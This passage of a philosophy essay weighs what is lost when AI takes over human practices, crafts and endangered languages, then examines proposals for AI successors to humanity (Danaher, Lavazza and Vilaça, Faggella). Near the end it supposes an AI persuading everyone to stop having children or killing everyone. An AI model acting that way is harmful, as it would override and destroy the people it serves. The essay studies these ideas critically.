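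The conclusion is only that people lose something in a takeover, which leaves open whether they gain more. The institute director who locked away the malaria vaccine was wrong even if her staff stood to lose the good of a scientist's life.

A practice does not necessarily fail once machines do most of the work. If the number of portrait painters fell from ten thousand to ten, many people would miss out on the painter's life, but the practice would still have people to carry it on. Even the last portrait painter could live that life fully without a successor. On this argument, human successors matter because they too would have had the goods of the practice. That is a reason to want a practice to continue, but it is a weaker claim than saying that today's painters will have painted in vain if nobody follows them.

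Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives a different reason for keeping people involved. Yao generously assumes that AI carries out every specified task without error, then distinguishes three claims. The first is that a task may become unnecessary, as grinding grain has for most people. The second is that a skill may become less worth teaching. The third, which is much stronger, is that the practice through which people acquired an ability no longer matters because they can get the output without it. Yao thinks many people jump from the first two claims to the third.

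Yao mainly fears that people will lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair the work that machines do in their name. That is a strong argument for training doctors, lawyers and officials, but a much weaker one for training portrait painters, since nobody has to answer for a portrait as an official has to answer for refusing someone a benefit. Yao also lists participation among the capacities worth keeping, arguing that shared practice teaches people to listen, object and justify themselves. But people could learn those things in many practices, while the good of the painter's life is available only in painting.

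### Too wide or too narrow?

Critics have complained for decades that nobody can tell where MacIntyre's practices begin and end. Bricklaying has apprenticeships, a long history and standards that bricklayers argue about, so MacIntyre's exclusion of it looks a little snobbish. Yet scholars have claimed many other activities as practices. *Practice, Reason, and the Good* (Bernacchio and Sinnicks, 2025) lists accounting, banking, human resource management and management itself among them. If all of these qualify, a takeover of the work would destroy internal goods in nearly every office, and the argument would hardly help anyone decide what to protect.

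MacIntyre's remark that only participants can judge internal goods adds to the difficulty, since nobody has taken part in every trade. In *Practices, Governance, and Politics* (2014), Matthew Sinnicks argued that the concept of a practice has a "cognitive closure" that makes it hard to apply generally. But in *Moral education at work* (2019), he argued that it is flexible enough to include productive and profitable work.

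The argument doesn't need a sharp boundary between practices and other activities. Its first premise requires only that some goods consist in taking part, and a bricklayer may have those goods whether or not bricklaying counts as a practice. The boundary does affect how large the loss would be, but whether a machine could make the project succeed is a better guide to that than any definition. For example, many accountants would be glad to see tax returns done, even by a machine.

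### Carrying on anyway

People could go on painting, farming or proving theorems for enjoyment even when machines can do these things, just as they still play chess. If so, the fourth premise is false, and machines could deliver the products without depriving anyone of the goods of taking part.

This is logically right, since AI could take over the work without forcing anybody to stop. But whether people would carry on depends largely on the external goods that MacIntyre distrusts. The child in his example started playing chess for sweets, and without them would never have discovered the game's other rewards. Many adults similarly enter a practice because they need a job, and find after some years that they care about the work. If AI does the work, the wage that brought many practitioners in disappears.

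Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, introduces the term "capacity-hostile environments" for cases in which AI gets in the way of people developing their abilities. The term fits a young illustrator who is free to draw but has no clients, no studio to train in and no older colleague to correct how they draw hands. Yao adds that such losses build up, since each task people successfully delegate removes a chance to learn.

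The damage will vary with how far a practice depended on wages. Members of a male voice choir can sing whether or not anyone needs them to, and the Rhymney choir lost most of its singers without any competition from machines. A choir could even gain if AI left people with more free time, provided they had enough money to live on. Experimental physics is far more exposed. It needs salaries, expensive equipment and years of training, which governments pay for mainly to get results.

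### Work that somebody needs

Some practices have a further difficulty, because their goods may depend on other people needing the product. In a 1994 reply to his critics, MacIntyre compared a fishing crew that works only for pay with one whose members have come to care about fishing well and about each other. The second crew and their families stay with fishing through poor catches and low wages. He admired this crew, whose courage and loyalty matter because the village depends on the fish.

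If machines fill the village's freezers, the crew can still go to sea, but a man who risks his life in a storm to bring home food that nobody needs is closer to reckless than to brave. David Miller had already made a general form of this objection in *Virtues and Practices*. He distinguishes self-contained practices from purposive ones, which serve some social purpose beyond themselves, and argues that any defence of the virtues has to rest on those purposes and not on internal goods. If he is right, AI could spoil a purposive practice simply by meeting the need it serves, even if everyone remained free to take part.

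Farming could lose something if communities no longer depended on people to do it, whereas chess would not, because no village ever lived on chess. People might still farm for pleasure, as they light fires in centrally heated houses and sail even though engines took over the cargo trade. They would keep many of the skills and some of the companionship. But a family that grew wheat as a hobby could give up after a bad summer, because its neighbours would not depend on the harvest.

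So the reply that people could carry on for fun works least well for the practices MacIntyre most admired. But this is not much of a reason to restrict AI, since nobody should keep a village hungry so that its fishermen can be brave. When AI meets a real need, the practice still suffers a real loss, which people should usually accept.

### Why should an outsider care?

Someone who has never painted or fished may ask why the goods of painters and fishermen should count against cheaper and better products. Bernacchio and Sinnicks take this challenge seriously, using banking as their example. Traditional bankers may have thought it obvious that their practice was worth preserving, but an outsider could answer, just as reasonably, that efficiency and economic growth mattered more. The bankers could not refute this by appealing to the internal goods of banking.

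MacIntyre came to think that his early account needed outside support, and in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he grounded it in human nature. He argued that people have to learn to step back from what they want and ask whether it is good, and that they learn this chiefly by taking part in practices, whose standards do not depend on anyone's wishes. Bernacchio and Sinnicks give the example of a young basketball player who watches videos of Steph Curry and sees that a favourite way of shooting is not good enough. A wrestler who has to make a weight limit learns that a craving for fast food is no reason to eat it.

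This gives the outsider a reason to care, but it changes what the argument protects. If practices matter because they teach people to reason about what they want, then people need some practices, but no particular practice has to have human practitioners. The wrestler could have learned the same lesson from the violin. A takeover that left nobody painting portraits would do little harm as long as chess, football and choirs were still open to everyone, while one that removed people from nearly all practices at once would be a disaster. Even then, family life might remain. MacIntyre counts making and sustaining a family as a practice, and it is where a child first learns that wanting something is not enough.

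## Traditions, crafts and languages that live only in people

MacIntyre's later argument gives people a reason to keep some practices going, but it does not favour any particular one. Someone who speaks an endangered language or builds shrines by hand usually wants that specific tradition to continue, and would take little comfort in hearing that their grandchildren could learn the same good judgement from football. Scheffler's lectures include an account of why people care about traditions and what they hope for from those who inherit them.

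### Custodians

Scheffler notes that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last, but people can look after what they value only while they are alive. Traditions are one way round this limit. He describes them as practices that people organise to preserve what they value beyond the lifetime of any one person or generation. A flourishing tradition has far more resources than any one member, and its members can think of themselves as custodians of values that will one day belong to their successors.

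Scheffler thinks many people are troubled by a future that has nothing to do with them, and that personal ties and shared traditions make it more like "a party one had to leave early". Members of a tradition know that they will not be alive in a hundred years, but they can imagine people they would have felt at home with.

Both hopes depend on what the successors are like. For Scheffler, valuing something involves believing it is worthwhile, having feelings about it that seem justified, and treating it as a source of reasons to act. People disagree about whether an AI system could ever do this, but a sound archive certainly cannot, so a tradition can leave a complete record and still have no successors.

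Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, discusses a dilemma about why anyone should follow a tradition, which Scheffler had raised in an earlier essay. The mere fact that people did something in the past is no reason to do it again. But if the reason lies in the values behind the custom, someone who had never heard of the tradition could act on those values too, so the tradition itself seems to give no reason to follow it.

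Scheffler answers that people have several reasons to value a tradition for its own sake. It establishes useful conventions, such as a shared day of rest, and it stores more experience than anyone could gather in a lifetime. It also gives people a sense of belonging, and some follow it out of loyalty to a person they love. Kumar objects that the first two reasons make tradition a means to something else. If people value stored experience because it helps them judge the present well, anything that helped them equally well could replace the tradition.

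AI strengthens this objection, because a machine could hold a craft's accumulated experience and give advice on request. If that were all people wanted from a tradition, only its results would need carrying on. But people also want belonging and loyalty, which depend on others.

### Contribution and attachment

Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, reads Scheffler as saying that much of the meaning in our lives comes from contributing to the well-being of later people. Metz thinks attachment to humanity's flourishing matters more. Attachment and contribution don't always go together. A retired singer who has moved to Australia may be deeply attached to the Rhymney choir but do nothing for it, while a builder may mend the roof of its rehearsal room without caring about the choir.

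If AI takes over the work, the greatest loss is people's ability to contribute. Someone who worked on medicines or bridges that AI would have produced anyway has added little to the lives of later people. People can still be attached to humanity, because it may be flourishing more than ever, which would give them reason to be glad.

Replacement works less well for attachment, because the thing people were attached to no longer exists. Flourishing machines would be no more of a substitute than a stranger's thriving child would be to bereaved parents. The contribution that Metz finds in Scheffler is to the well-being of the human race, which would have ended even if machines could use the books and music people left behind. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, adds that Scheffler's later book is about future generations, as opposed to future persons or sentient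 beings in general. So even machines that were persons would not automatically be the successors Scheffler has in mind.

Attachment to one tradition is harder to satisfy than attachment to humanity. A takeover that left people healthier, richer and happier would satisfy someone who cared about humanity in general, even if nobody in Rhymney sang any more.

### The shrine at Ise

Ise Jingu, in central Japan, is the country's most revered Shinto shrine, and people have torn it down and rebuilt it about every twenty years since 690. The 63rd rebuilding began in 2025 and ends in 2033. It will cost about $390 million and replace all 125 buildings, according to The Independent's *Why Japan’s most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* (2025). Some renewal is necessary because the pillars stand directly in the earth under a thatched roof and eventually rot. The Encyclopedia of Shinto's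 *Shikinensengū* lists 14,000 pieces of timber and 25,000 sheaves of reed for one rebuilding, along with 122,000 carpenters, a figure that presumably counts days of work.

If robots carried out the next rebuilding, in the 2050s, and no carpenter could find fault with their work, they would comply with the tenth-century rule, which calls for new materials and for new buildings that function just like the old ones. They would also satisfy one aim described by Yosuke Kawanishi, a Shinto priest at Ise, who told reporters that "we want the deity to move into a beautiful, fresh, new shrine." In this respect Ise is a result project, with a deity as its beneficiary.

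The rebuilding's other aim is to pass on the skills. Filmscalpel's *Shikinen Sengu* quotes an introductory booklet about the shrine that describes know-how as "more important than the actual physical existence" of a building. The 20-year interval suits this aim well, whatever the original reason for it. A carpenter who learns the work at 20 can lead it at 40 and advise at 60. Forestry skills also pass from one generation to the next. Soju Ikeda, who runs a lumber company and a society that preserves traditional felling skills, first went to the tree-cutting ceremony forty years ago, when he drove his grandfather there. According to *Ise Jingu*, a text from Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), the shrine began a 200-year programme of planting cypress for future rebuildings around ninety years ago, so later generations will have to finish it.

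If robots rebuilt the shrine perfectly, the rebuilding would succeed as a result project but fail as a participation project. The apprentices of the 2050s would not have learned to build the shrine, and the dozens of men who drag two-ton logs through the river to it would have had no part in the work.

Civil war stopped the rebuilding of the Inner Shrine at Ise for more than 120 years after 1462, so no carpenter from the last rebuilding could have been alive to teach the people who resumed it in 1585. The skills must have survived in other work, or people must have recovered them from records and surviving buildings. A break in teaching at Ise therefore need not end the tradition. But sixteenth-century Japan had many people who built in wood by hand, and a country where robots did all the building would have none.

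Some shrines may have no human builders available. Yukio Lippit, an architectural historian at Harvard, told reporters that many other shrines that were once rebuilt regularly no longer are, and the number of shrines has fallen sharply as the population shrinks and young people leave the countryside. A village with no carpenters left would be sensible to accept a shrine built by robots. It would still have a place to worship, though its building tradition would have ended.

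### What UNESCO protects

Governments recognised a similar difference between buildings and living skills when they adopted a convention on intangible cultural heritage in 2003, three decades after one on monuments and natural sites. According to Smeets (2025), in *Definitions and Glossaries for UNESCO’s 2003 Convention*, the convention has only three definitions, which makes the first, of intangible heritage, especially important. UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) defines it as the practices, expressions, knowledge and skills that communities recognise as part of their cultural heritage. Communities pass this heritage from generation to generation, and it is "constantly recreated by communities and groups" in response to their environment and history.

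A perfect recording of a song that nobody sings does not fit this definition, because no community is transmitting or re-creating the song. The convention lists documentation as one way of safeguarding heritage, alongside education, transmission and revitalisation. But safeguarding is meant to keep the heritage viable, and Article 15 commits governments to seek the widest possible participation of the people who create, maintain and transmit it.

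This does not prove that a living tradition matters more than a record of one, because the definition mainly determines what governments will list and pay for. The drafters also had no reason in 2003 to consider whether machines could belong to a community. Still, more than 90 per cent of UNESCO's member states have ratified the convention, so the idea that some heritage exists only while people keep it up is not a fringe one.

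### A voice without a community

The convention covers language as a vehicle of heritage, and languages may soon be the clearest cases of heritage that is recorded but no longer practised. Ainu, the language of the indigenous people of northern Japan, is already close to this point. *Ainu language*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts the number of native speakers of the Hokkaido variety at two by 2008. Kyoto University (2020) announced the first systems for recognising and synthesising Ainu speech, which its researchers built with recordings from two Ainu museums. Specialists in Ainu and people working on Ainu archives rated the systems highly, and the researchers hoped they would help with both teaching and archives.

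Even if a much better system could discuss any subject in faultless Ainu, people still wouldn't be telling jokes in it at work or quarrelling in it at home. It would also be hard to know whether the system's Ainu was faultless. Millions of people can tell when an English-language chatbot invents a word, but learners of Ainu might adopt a plausible word that the system had invented.

A synthetic voice also does little about the reasons people stopped speaking. Melbourne Asia Review's *Bridging the gap between reality and Japan’s Ainu Cultural Policy* describes a lack of places where it feels safe to be Ainu, and people who hesitate to use or even learn the language in public because of discrimination. Eleven videos that the National Ainu Museum released in April 2026 address this problem more directly. The people in them wrote their own scripts in Ainu about their interests and thoughts, and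 recorded them in their own voices. If a synthesiser had read the same scripts, the videos would have presented the language without the people who speak it.

Danielle Boyer, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe in Michigan, makes Skobots, talking robots for children who are learning Indigenous languages. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can AI Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* explains that each robot interprets a child's question and picks a matching recording of a real child's voice. In July 2026, NPR's *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* followed her work with a 12-year-old who hopes to help preserve his language through robotics. Fewer than 10,000 people in the United States speak Anishinaabemowin, the group of languages that includes Ojibwe, and few people besides Boyer's grandmother are still fluent in her family's dialect. Boyer calls it "devastating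 to feel like your language could be lost". Even a robot that could answer every question would not remove that fear unless the children also spoke the language with each other.

Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator on Vancouver Island, told The Logic (2026) that the aim is speakers who "carry the soul of the language", and that decades of language education have not produced them. She blames rigid policies and teaching methods that do not fit Indigenous values, problems she sees as starting well before AI. In *AI for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (June 2026), the First Peoples' Cultural Council warned that companies are marketing AI to communities as an answer to many different problems, and set out the risks to consider before accepting such offers.

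Written records can make it possible to revive a language, though, as they did for Wôpanâak, the language of the Wampanoag people of Massachusetts. *Language Reclamation Four Case Studies* (Constantine, 2026) describes how the community rebuilt it from religious texts, vocabularies and documents that Wampanoag people had written in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The Wampanoag wills, deeds and petitions contained words for family relationships and land that the missionaries' texts could not have supplied. The revival project compiled a dictionary of more than 9,000 words and trained teachers, and the daughter of Jessie Little Doe Baird, one of the project's leaders, grew up speaking the language.

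A fluent machine might do far more to revive a language than old wills and prayer books did, and a community that lost its last speaker next year would be much better off with one. But Baird's daughter grew up speaking Wôpanâak because adults learned the language and used it with her, after the documents had already existed for centuries.

Language technology also depends on speakers. Manx has gone from a few hundred speakers in the 1960s to about 2,200, and they have published more than 300 hours of lessons, podcasts and interviews. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) uses community material of this kind to build speech recognition. In WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts*, Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, explained that he found an archive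 with enough material for him to learn Paiute but not enough to train a language model in the usual way. Better models may need fewer examples, so that obstacle may not last.

### Ten people for a prayer

Some rites have rules that require people, so machines cannot replace them however much the machines improve. Jewish law requires a quorum of ten adults, the minyan, for certain prayers, including the mourner's Kaddish. In Orthodox practice all ten must be men. They count toward the quorum however poorly they pray, and even a recording of an excellent cantor cannot take the place of one of them.

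Rabbis considered artificial beings long before computers. The Talmud tells how Rava, a Babylonian sage, created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira spoke to the man, got no answer, and told him to return to dust. In a ruling printed in 1712, Rabbi Tzvi Hirsch Ashkenazi asked whether such a creature, a golem, could complete a minyan, the quorum of ten for communal prayer. His family told of an ancestor who had made one. He saw an argument in favour, since the Talmud treats someone who brings up an orphan as the child's parent, so a righteous person's creation might count as that person's offspring and therefore as a member of the community. But he decided against it, reasoning that if Rava's man could have counted toward the ten, he would have been useful and Zeira would not have destroyed him.

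Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, thought the question was easier. A golem has no understanding, and the law already excludes children and others it regards as lacking sufficient understanding.

Neither ruling clearly covers a machine that can hold a conversation. Emden's reason weakens as machines appear to understand more, and Ashkenazi's precedent concerned a creature that could not reply. A firmer basis is the Mishnah's principle that someone who does not have an obligation cannot fulfil it on behalf of others. Under that principle, these people have to say the prayer themselves, however clever the machine is, because they are the ones who owe it. In 2019 the law committee of the Conservative movement, a more liberal branch of Judaism, approved a responsum on artificial intelligence by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who concluded that machines cannot perform commandments on behalf of Jews.

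Ise also has rites of this kind. Only priests perform the secret ceremonies, an imperial envoy announces the deity's departure by calling out three times in the dark, and the emperor worships from the palace, facing Ise. Even if robots built the whole shrine, priests would still have to move the deity into it.

Communities can change such rules. Conservative Judaism's law committee allowed congregations to count women in the minyan in 1973, and many now do. But women already belonged to the community, so counting them was a much smaller step than counting a machine would be.

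### Willing successors

If a tradition can't survive without new people, its members may be tempted to see the young as replacements. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, considers an extreme case in which people create later generations to sustain their own values, even though those generations will have lives barely worth living. He suggests that we might see this as treating them merely as means.

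This is a strong objection to compelling successors, but a much weaker one to inviting them. Scheffler's custodians hope that later people will share their values, and they can hope for this while leaving people free to refuse. Kumar notes that Scheffler thinks people are free to move beyond the traditions they grew up in. Children are a harder case, because parents pass on a language before a child can agree to anything. But every child learns a first language this way, and one who grows up with both Wôpanâak and English has more choices than one who has only English. By contrast, a parent who keeps a daughter out of university so that she will take over the family loom limits her choices.

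Because people are free to refuse, a participation project can fail without anyone having done wrong. If the young people of Rhymney prefer other music, Bernard Jenkins can be sad about it, but they have no obligation to join the choir's tenor section.

Some traditions should end. UNESCO's definition of intangible cultural heritage excludes practices that are incompatible with human rights instruments or with mutual respect among communities. For roughly three centuries, Italian choirs and opera houses used castrati, men who had been castrated as boys to keep their voices high. Alessandro Moreschi, a castrato who sang in the Sistine Chapel, recorded several pieces in 1902 and 1904, and nobody should want him to have successors. When the makers of the film *Farinelli* (1994) needed a castrato's voice, engineers blended recordings of a soprano and a countertenor. This was clearly better than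 creating another castrato, because it reproduced some of the beauty without the cruelty. People who defend a tradition because it needs human participants therefore have to show that taking part is good for those participants.

### Keeping something up only to preserve it

Preservation can also change a practice. Building boats because people need to fish is a living craft, but building one a year for visitors at a heritage festival may be closer to theatre. On this view, a tradition kept alive only by custodians has already become something else, and a robot could perform it about as well.

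Scheffler's definition makes preservation the organising purpose of a tradition, but on his account people preserve something they value for other reasons, so the definition may be less open to this objection than it seems. The rebuilding at Ise preserves carpentry, but the priests and many of the pilgrims are there for the deity, and the carpentry would probably not survive long if it were only a demonstration. The objection would be right if everyone involved valued the rebuilding only because it kept the rebuilding going.

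The requirement that communities keep re-creating their heritage supports the same conclusion. A group that repeats a dance exactly as somebody filmed it in 1950, and treats every change as a mistake, is preserving the film more than the dance. Similarly, learners who never coin a word for a phone are preserving a record of the language more than the language itself.

People who want to preserve a practice can restart it, even if preservation is a poor reason for it to exist. Adults learned Wôpanâak from dictionaries and old deeds in order to save it, but small children who grow up with a language mostly use it for everyday things, such as asking for breakfast.

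## The view that AI could be the heir

Wampanoag adults could revive their language because they had children to pass it on to. In Scheffler's infertile world, nobody would need the dictionary. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, proposes that artificial beings could take the place of children. He begins with an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which the android Data builds himself a daughter. Danaher thinks people should hope to become more like Data, though the writers wanted viewers to sympathise with Data's longing to be more human.

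He uses "artificial offspring" to mean beings that people design and make, directly or through other machines. They would perceive the world much as people do and care about many of the same things, but be far less prone to illness and injury. They would not have to be anyone's child in the ordinary sense or grow up in a family.

### Artificial offspring

The argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our present lives.
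2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning than having biological children is.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's conclusion is fairly modest. He offers people a way to make their present lives more meaningful, and he accepts that other moral considerations could outweigh it. He also allows for ordinary children, since people could raise families and build artificial offspring at the same time.

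Danaher takes the collective afterlife from Scheffler but redefines it to require only "human-like beings", not humans. He defends the change with the infertility scenario, in which people despair although nobody close to them dies early. He argues that what they care about therefore cannot be a family tie to later people. He concludes that they care whether later beings live in a similar way, which includes having similar ways of thinking, similar values and a willingness to build on existing knowledge, art and traditions.

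The infertility scenario suggests that people care about strangers, but all the strangers in it are human. It cannot show whether people want more humans or more beings who live as humans do, because the infertile world has neither.

A better test would add artificial offspring to the infertile world. Suppose nobody has had a child for 25 years, and a laboratory then introduces ten thousand androids who tell jokes, argue about politics and want to learn the cello. Some people would surely feel that there was a future again. Others might like the androids and still mourn the end of humanity.

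Danaher imagines that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings, and that a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause about as much despair as Scheffler's asteroid. It might, but that would not show that the artificial beings are our heirs, because people would also be horrified to learn that an asteroid was about to destroy a friendly civilisation on another planet, which would not be their heir.

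Danaher defends the fourth step, that artificial offspring would be better than biological ones, mainly by arguing that they would be sturdier. They could work tirelessly at science and moral improvement, with less weakness of will. They could travel between stars because they would not need oxygen or water and would live long enough to arrive. Danaher sees this as a partial answer to Mark Johnston, who objected that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme, with each generation relying on the next to give its life meaning. Beings who could outlive the sun would at least keep the scheme going longer. Artificial offspring would also spare women the burdens of pregnancy, and engineers might give them a warning system that did the job of pain without hurting.

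Danaher admits that nobody knows whether a longer future makes present lives more meaningful, but he recommends hedging because he sees no apparent downside to trying. Later in the paper, he discusses a serious one, the fear that smarter-than-human robots could threaten humanity's existence. He asks only that people proceed with care, and he wants the offspring to have abilities within or slightly beyond the human range so that they go on caring about human projects, but AI companies are not keeping to that limit.

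### Feelings and bodies

Many people would object that a machine has no feelings. Danaher agrees that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is probably valuable in later generations. But nobody can observe another person's experience directly, and parents infer their children's feelings from behavior. He thinks people should infer feelings in artificial offspring that behaved the same way. In his view, the possibility that they feel nothing should worry us no more than the possibility that all future humans will be "zombies", philosophers' term for beings that act like us but have no inner experience.

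Parents, however, have evidence besides behaviour, because they know that their children have the same kind of brain as they do. Behaviour is also weaker evidence of consciousness in a machine that has learned from human writing. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing a machine for consciousness by, for example, asking whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self and seeing how it handles ideas such as reincarnation. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, expect that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. A model trained on thousands of human discussions of the soul would be able to give the expected answers whether or not it was conscious.

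In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that whether an AI could count as one of us depends on what we are. If we are biological organisms, no digital system could be one of us, however human it seemed. If we are minds and consciousness requires living tissue, only a partly biological machine could qualify. If we are minds and the right organisation of mental states is enough, an ordinary AI system might. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that characterises us. He adds that they could still deserve moral consideration, as many animals do, without being part of humanity. An AI could therefore deserve good treatment even if it had no claim to be our heir.

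Another objection is that if our values come from being creatures who get hungry, tired and old, robots that never do may not share them. Danaher replies that engineers could give artificial beings bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He adds that the projects that matter most, such as knowledge, art and the relief of suffering, have little to do with biology, and that people usually turn to them once their basic needs are met. If something were still missing, the heirs' greater success at these projects might make up for it.

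### Which projects the heirs could take up

That reply depends heavily on its examples, which tend to be projects that need only their results carried on. Knowledge is the easiest case. An astronomer who wanted a complete map of the galaxy could hardly ask for better successors than beings who never tire and can travel to its far side.

The relief of suffering fits less well, because heirs who never got cancer would have no patients to cure. They might treat sick animals instead, but that would be a different project, though a worthwhile one. Nobody can inherit personal achievements, which Danaher has written about with Sven Nyholm.

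Crafts pose a deeper difficulty for this view. The carpenters at the Ise shrine pass on their skills every twenty years because they grow old. A robot that could work for a thousand years, and copy its skill to another robot in seconds, would not need to train anyone. Similarly, an android treble in the Auckland choir whose voice never broke could keep his place permanently, so the choir would never need to admit another boy.

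Rites also change when their performers hardly ever die. Children traditionally say the mourner's Kaddish for a parent, and AIs, having no parents, would rarely have reason to say it. They could say it for us, which some people might find comforting. But if only someone who is obligated to say it can fulfil the obligation, AIs would first have to be obligated.

Family life is the hardest case for this view. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue that the special good of being a parent depends on the child's vulnerability and dependence. In his third lecture, Scheffler extends the point to many other values, which he thinks make sense only for beings who can be harmed. Danaher answers that artificial offspring could still have accidents, be attacked or lose power, and that they might start out dependent and have to learn. But he also counts it as an advantage that they could be created as adults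 who need no parents, because no one could then neglect them.

The makers of artificial offspring would have to choose between giving them long childhoods and making them sturdier. Offspring with long childhoods could learn songs from their elders, and some would be bad at it or refuse. That would make them far more plausible heirs to a choir or a family, but it would bring back many of the risks that made artificial offspring look better than children. Sturdier offspring would be good heirs to projects that need only their results carried on. Their advantages for participation projects would be much smaller, because many of those projects consist partly of one generation teaching the next.

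Human descendants abandon crafts and rites too. No one can guarantee that Ise Shrine will have a carpenter in the year 2500, and an artificial being that chose to learn the work would be better for the tradition than a human who did not.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça propose AI successors in case humans cannot save themselves. They imagine a threat that develops slowly enough for people to prepare, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They draw on Guy Kahane's argument that humans have great cosmic importance if life on earth is the only thing of value in the universe, and they think people should try to save some of that value.

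Lavazza and Vilaça's model is Klara, the humanoid robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). The mother of a seriously ill girl asks Klara to study her daughter so that Klara can take the girl's place if she dies. In Lavazza and Vilaça's plan, many robots would learn particular people's memories, habits and tastes, while others would combine traits that suited the new society. In a reply to another critic, Walter Glannon, they explain that this means instructing an AI system so that it has typically human dispositions and as much human knowledge as possible, not uploading anyone's mind.

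Somebody would have to decide which people and which traits to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world could agree in time by ordinary voting, so they suggest a vote to hand the choice to a machine-learning system, which would select whatever best expressed the value of life on earth and could survive the new conditions. That would give the system enormous power over what lasted, and if it selected for a smoothly functioning society, it could easily leave out a language with two speakers.

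Lavazza and Vilaça expect that robot successors would probably not be conscious, and accept that such successors would preserve only part of what people value, but still think they would be worth making. Unconscious robots could behave well towards others, much as Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, gives up one of her own components in the hope of saving a girl. They could also try to restart life from simple chemicals and guide its evolution towards conscious beings. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore give the robots an "intermediate" value, higher than a tool's and lower than a person's. They add that unconscious machines could pursue knowledge, probably better than people do.

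Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, agrees that planning for the worst is reasonable but questions how good this insurance would be, partly because it covers some disasters better than others. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might hold off a hostile superintelligence. Erler points out that a network strong enough to do that could presumably have stopped the superintelligence from killing everyone in the first place.

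His main objection concerns consciousness. He thinks few people would choose extra years of life spent like a sleepwalker, completely unaware of what they were doing, even if they became superb pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also doubts that there would be much value in a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, all advancing science and culture with no conscious being to notice.

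A scientist might accept the sleepwalking years if they produced a cure for somebody else. But in Erler's example nobody else is left to benefit, as with the vaccine that arrives after the last patient has died. His objection to unconscious heirs therefore applies to projects that need only their results carried on, as well as to music. He concludes that Lavazza and Vilaça's argument actually supports trying to build conscious AI.

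Lavazza and Vilaça reply to him that people can work to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. They concede that a "zombie AI" that blindly carried out orders would not preserve the value of human beings. They defend successors that would look after human heritage and create new forms of life able to become conscious, and suggest that these successors might be hybrids containing lab-grown brain tissue.

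This concedes most of what Erler asked for. The unconscious robot becomes a caretaker, like the archives that kept the Wampanoag deeds until someone could read them again.

### Worthy successors

Some people want AI to take over even if no disaster makes it necessary. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he organised on the subject in New York in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

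Faggella thinks a worthy successor must be conscious and must have what he calls autopoiesis, the power to keep developing and to create new kinds of value. Many possible machines would fail this test, so he does not welcome every AI that might displace us. He discussed the two traits, and the successions people should avoid, with the journalist Robert Wright in a January 2026 conversation that Wright (2026) published as *AI After Us*. Faggella is less careful on social media, where he has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on earth.

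The difference between Faggella's successor and Danaher's artificial offspring matters for nearly every project. Danaher wants beings who care about what we care about and carry it on, so he limits how far their abilities may exceed ours. Faggella values a successor partly for discovering goods that people have never imagined. He might be completely satisfied with an AI that dropped medicine, chess and choral singing for something no human could understand, but such an AI would hardly be our heir.

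*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, explains why such ideas spread. Kulveit suggests that they relieve a conflict in people who fear that AI could end humanity while they watch or help it advance. Seeing humans as cruel and irrational apes makes losing them seem less dreadful. He may well be right about the psychology, but a comforting belief can still be true. His explanation is therefore a reason for caution, not a refutation.

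### Whether replacement would be extinction

Philosophers who study human extinction disagree about why it would be bad, so they also judge replacement differently. Some think extinction would be bad only because of any suffering and early deaths involved. Jan Narveson argued in 1967 that it would not be bad if people freely decided to have no more children, even if humanity ended as a result. On this view, an AI would do no wrong if it used honest argument to persuade everyone to stop having children. If it killed everyone, that would be a catastrophe for the people who died, however capable the machines left behind were.

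Others think that the end of humanity would be a further loss, on top of any deaths. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between the 99 per cent war and peace. Survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation, but if everybody died, everything humanity might have gone on to do would be lost. On this view, it matters a great deal what the heirs are like, since good ones might do some of what humanity would have done.

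Some proponents define their terms broadly enough to include AI successors. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under definitions like these, an AI could kill eight billion people without causing human extinction. Two politicians could both promise to prevent extinction and disagree completely about whether replacement by AI counts.

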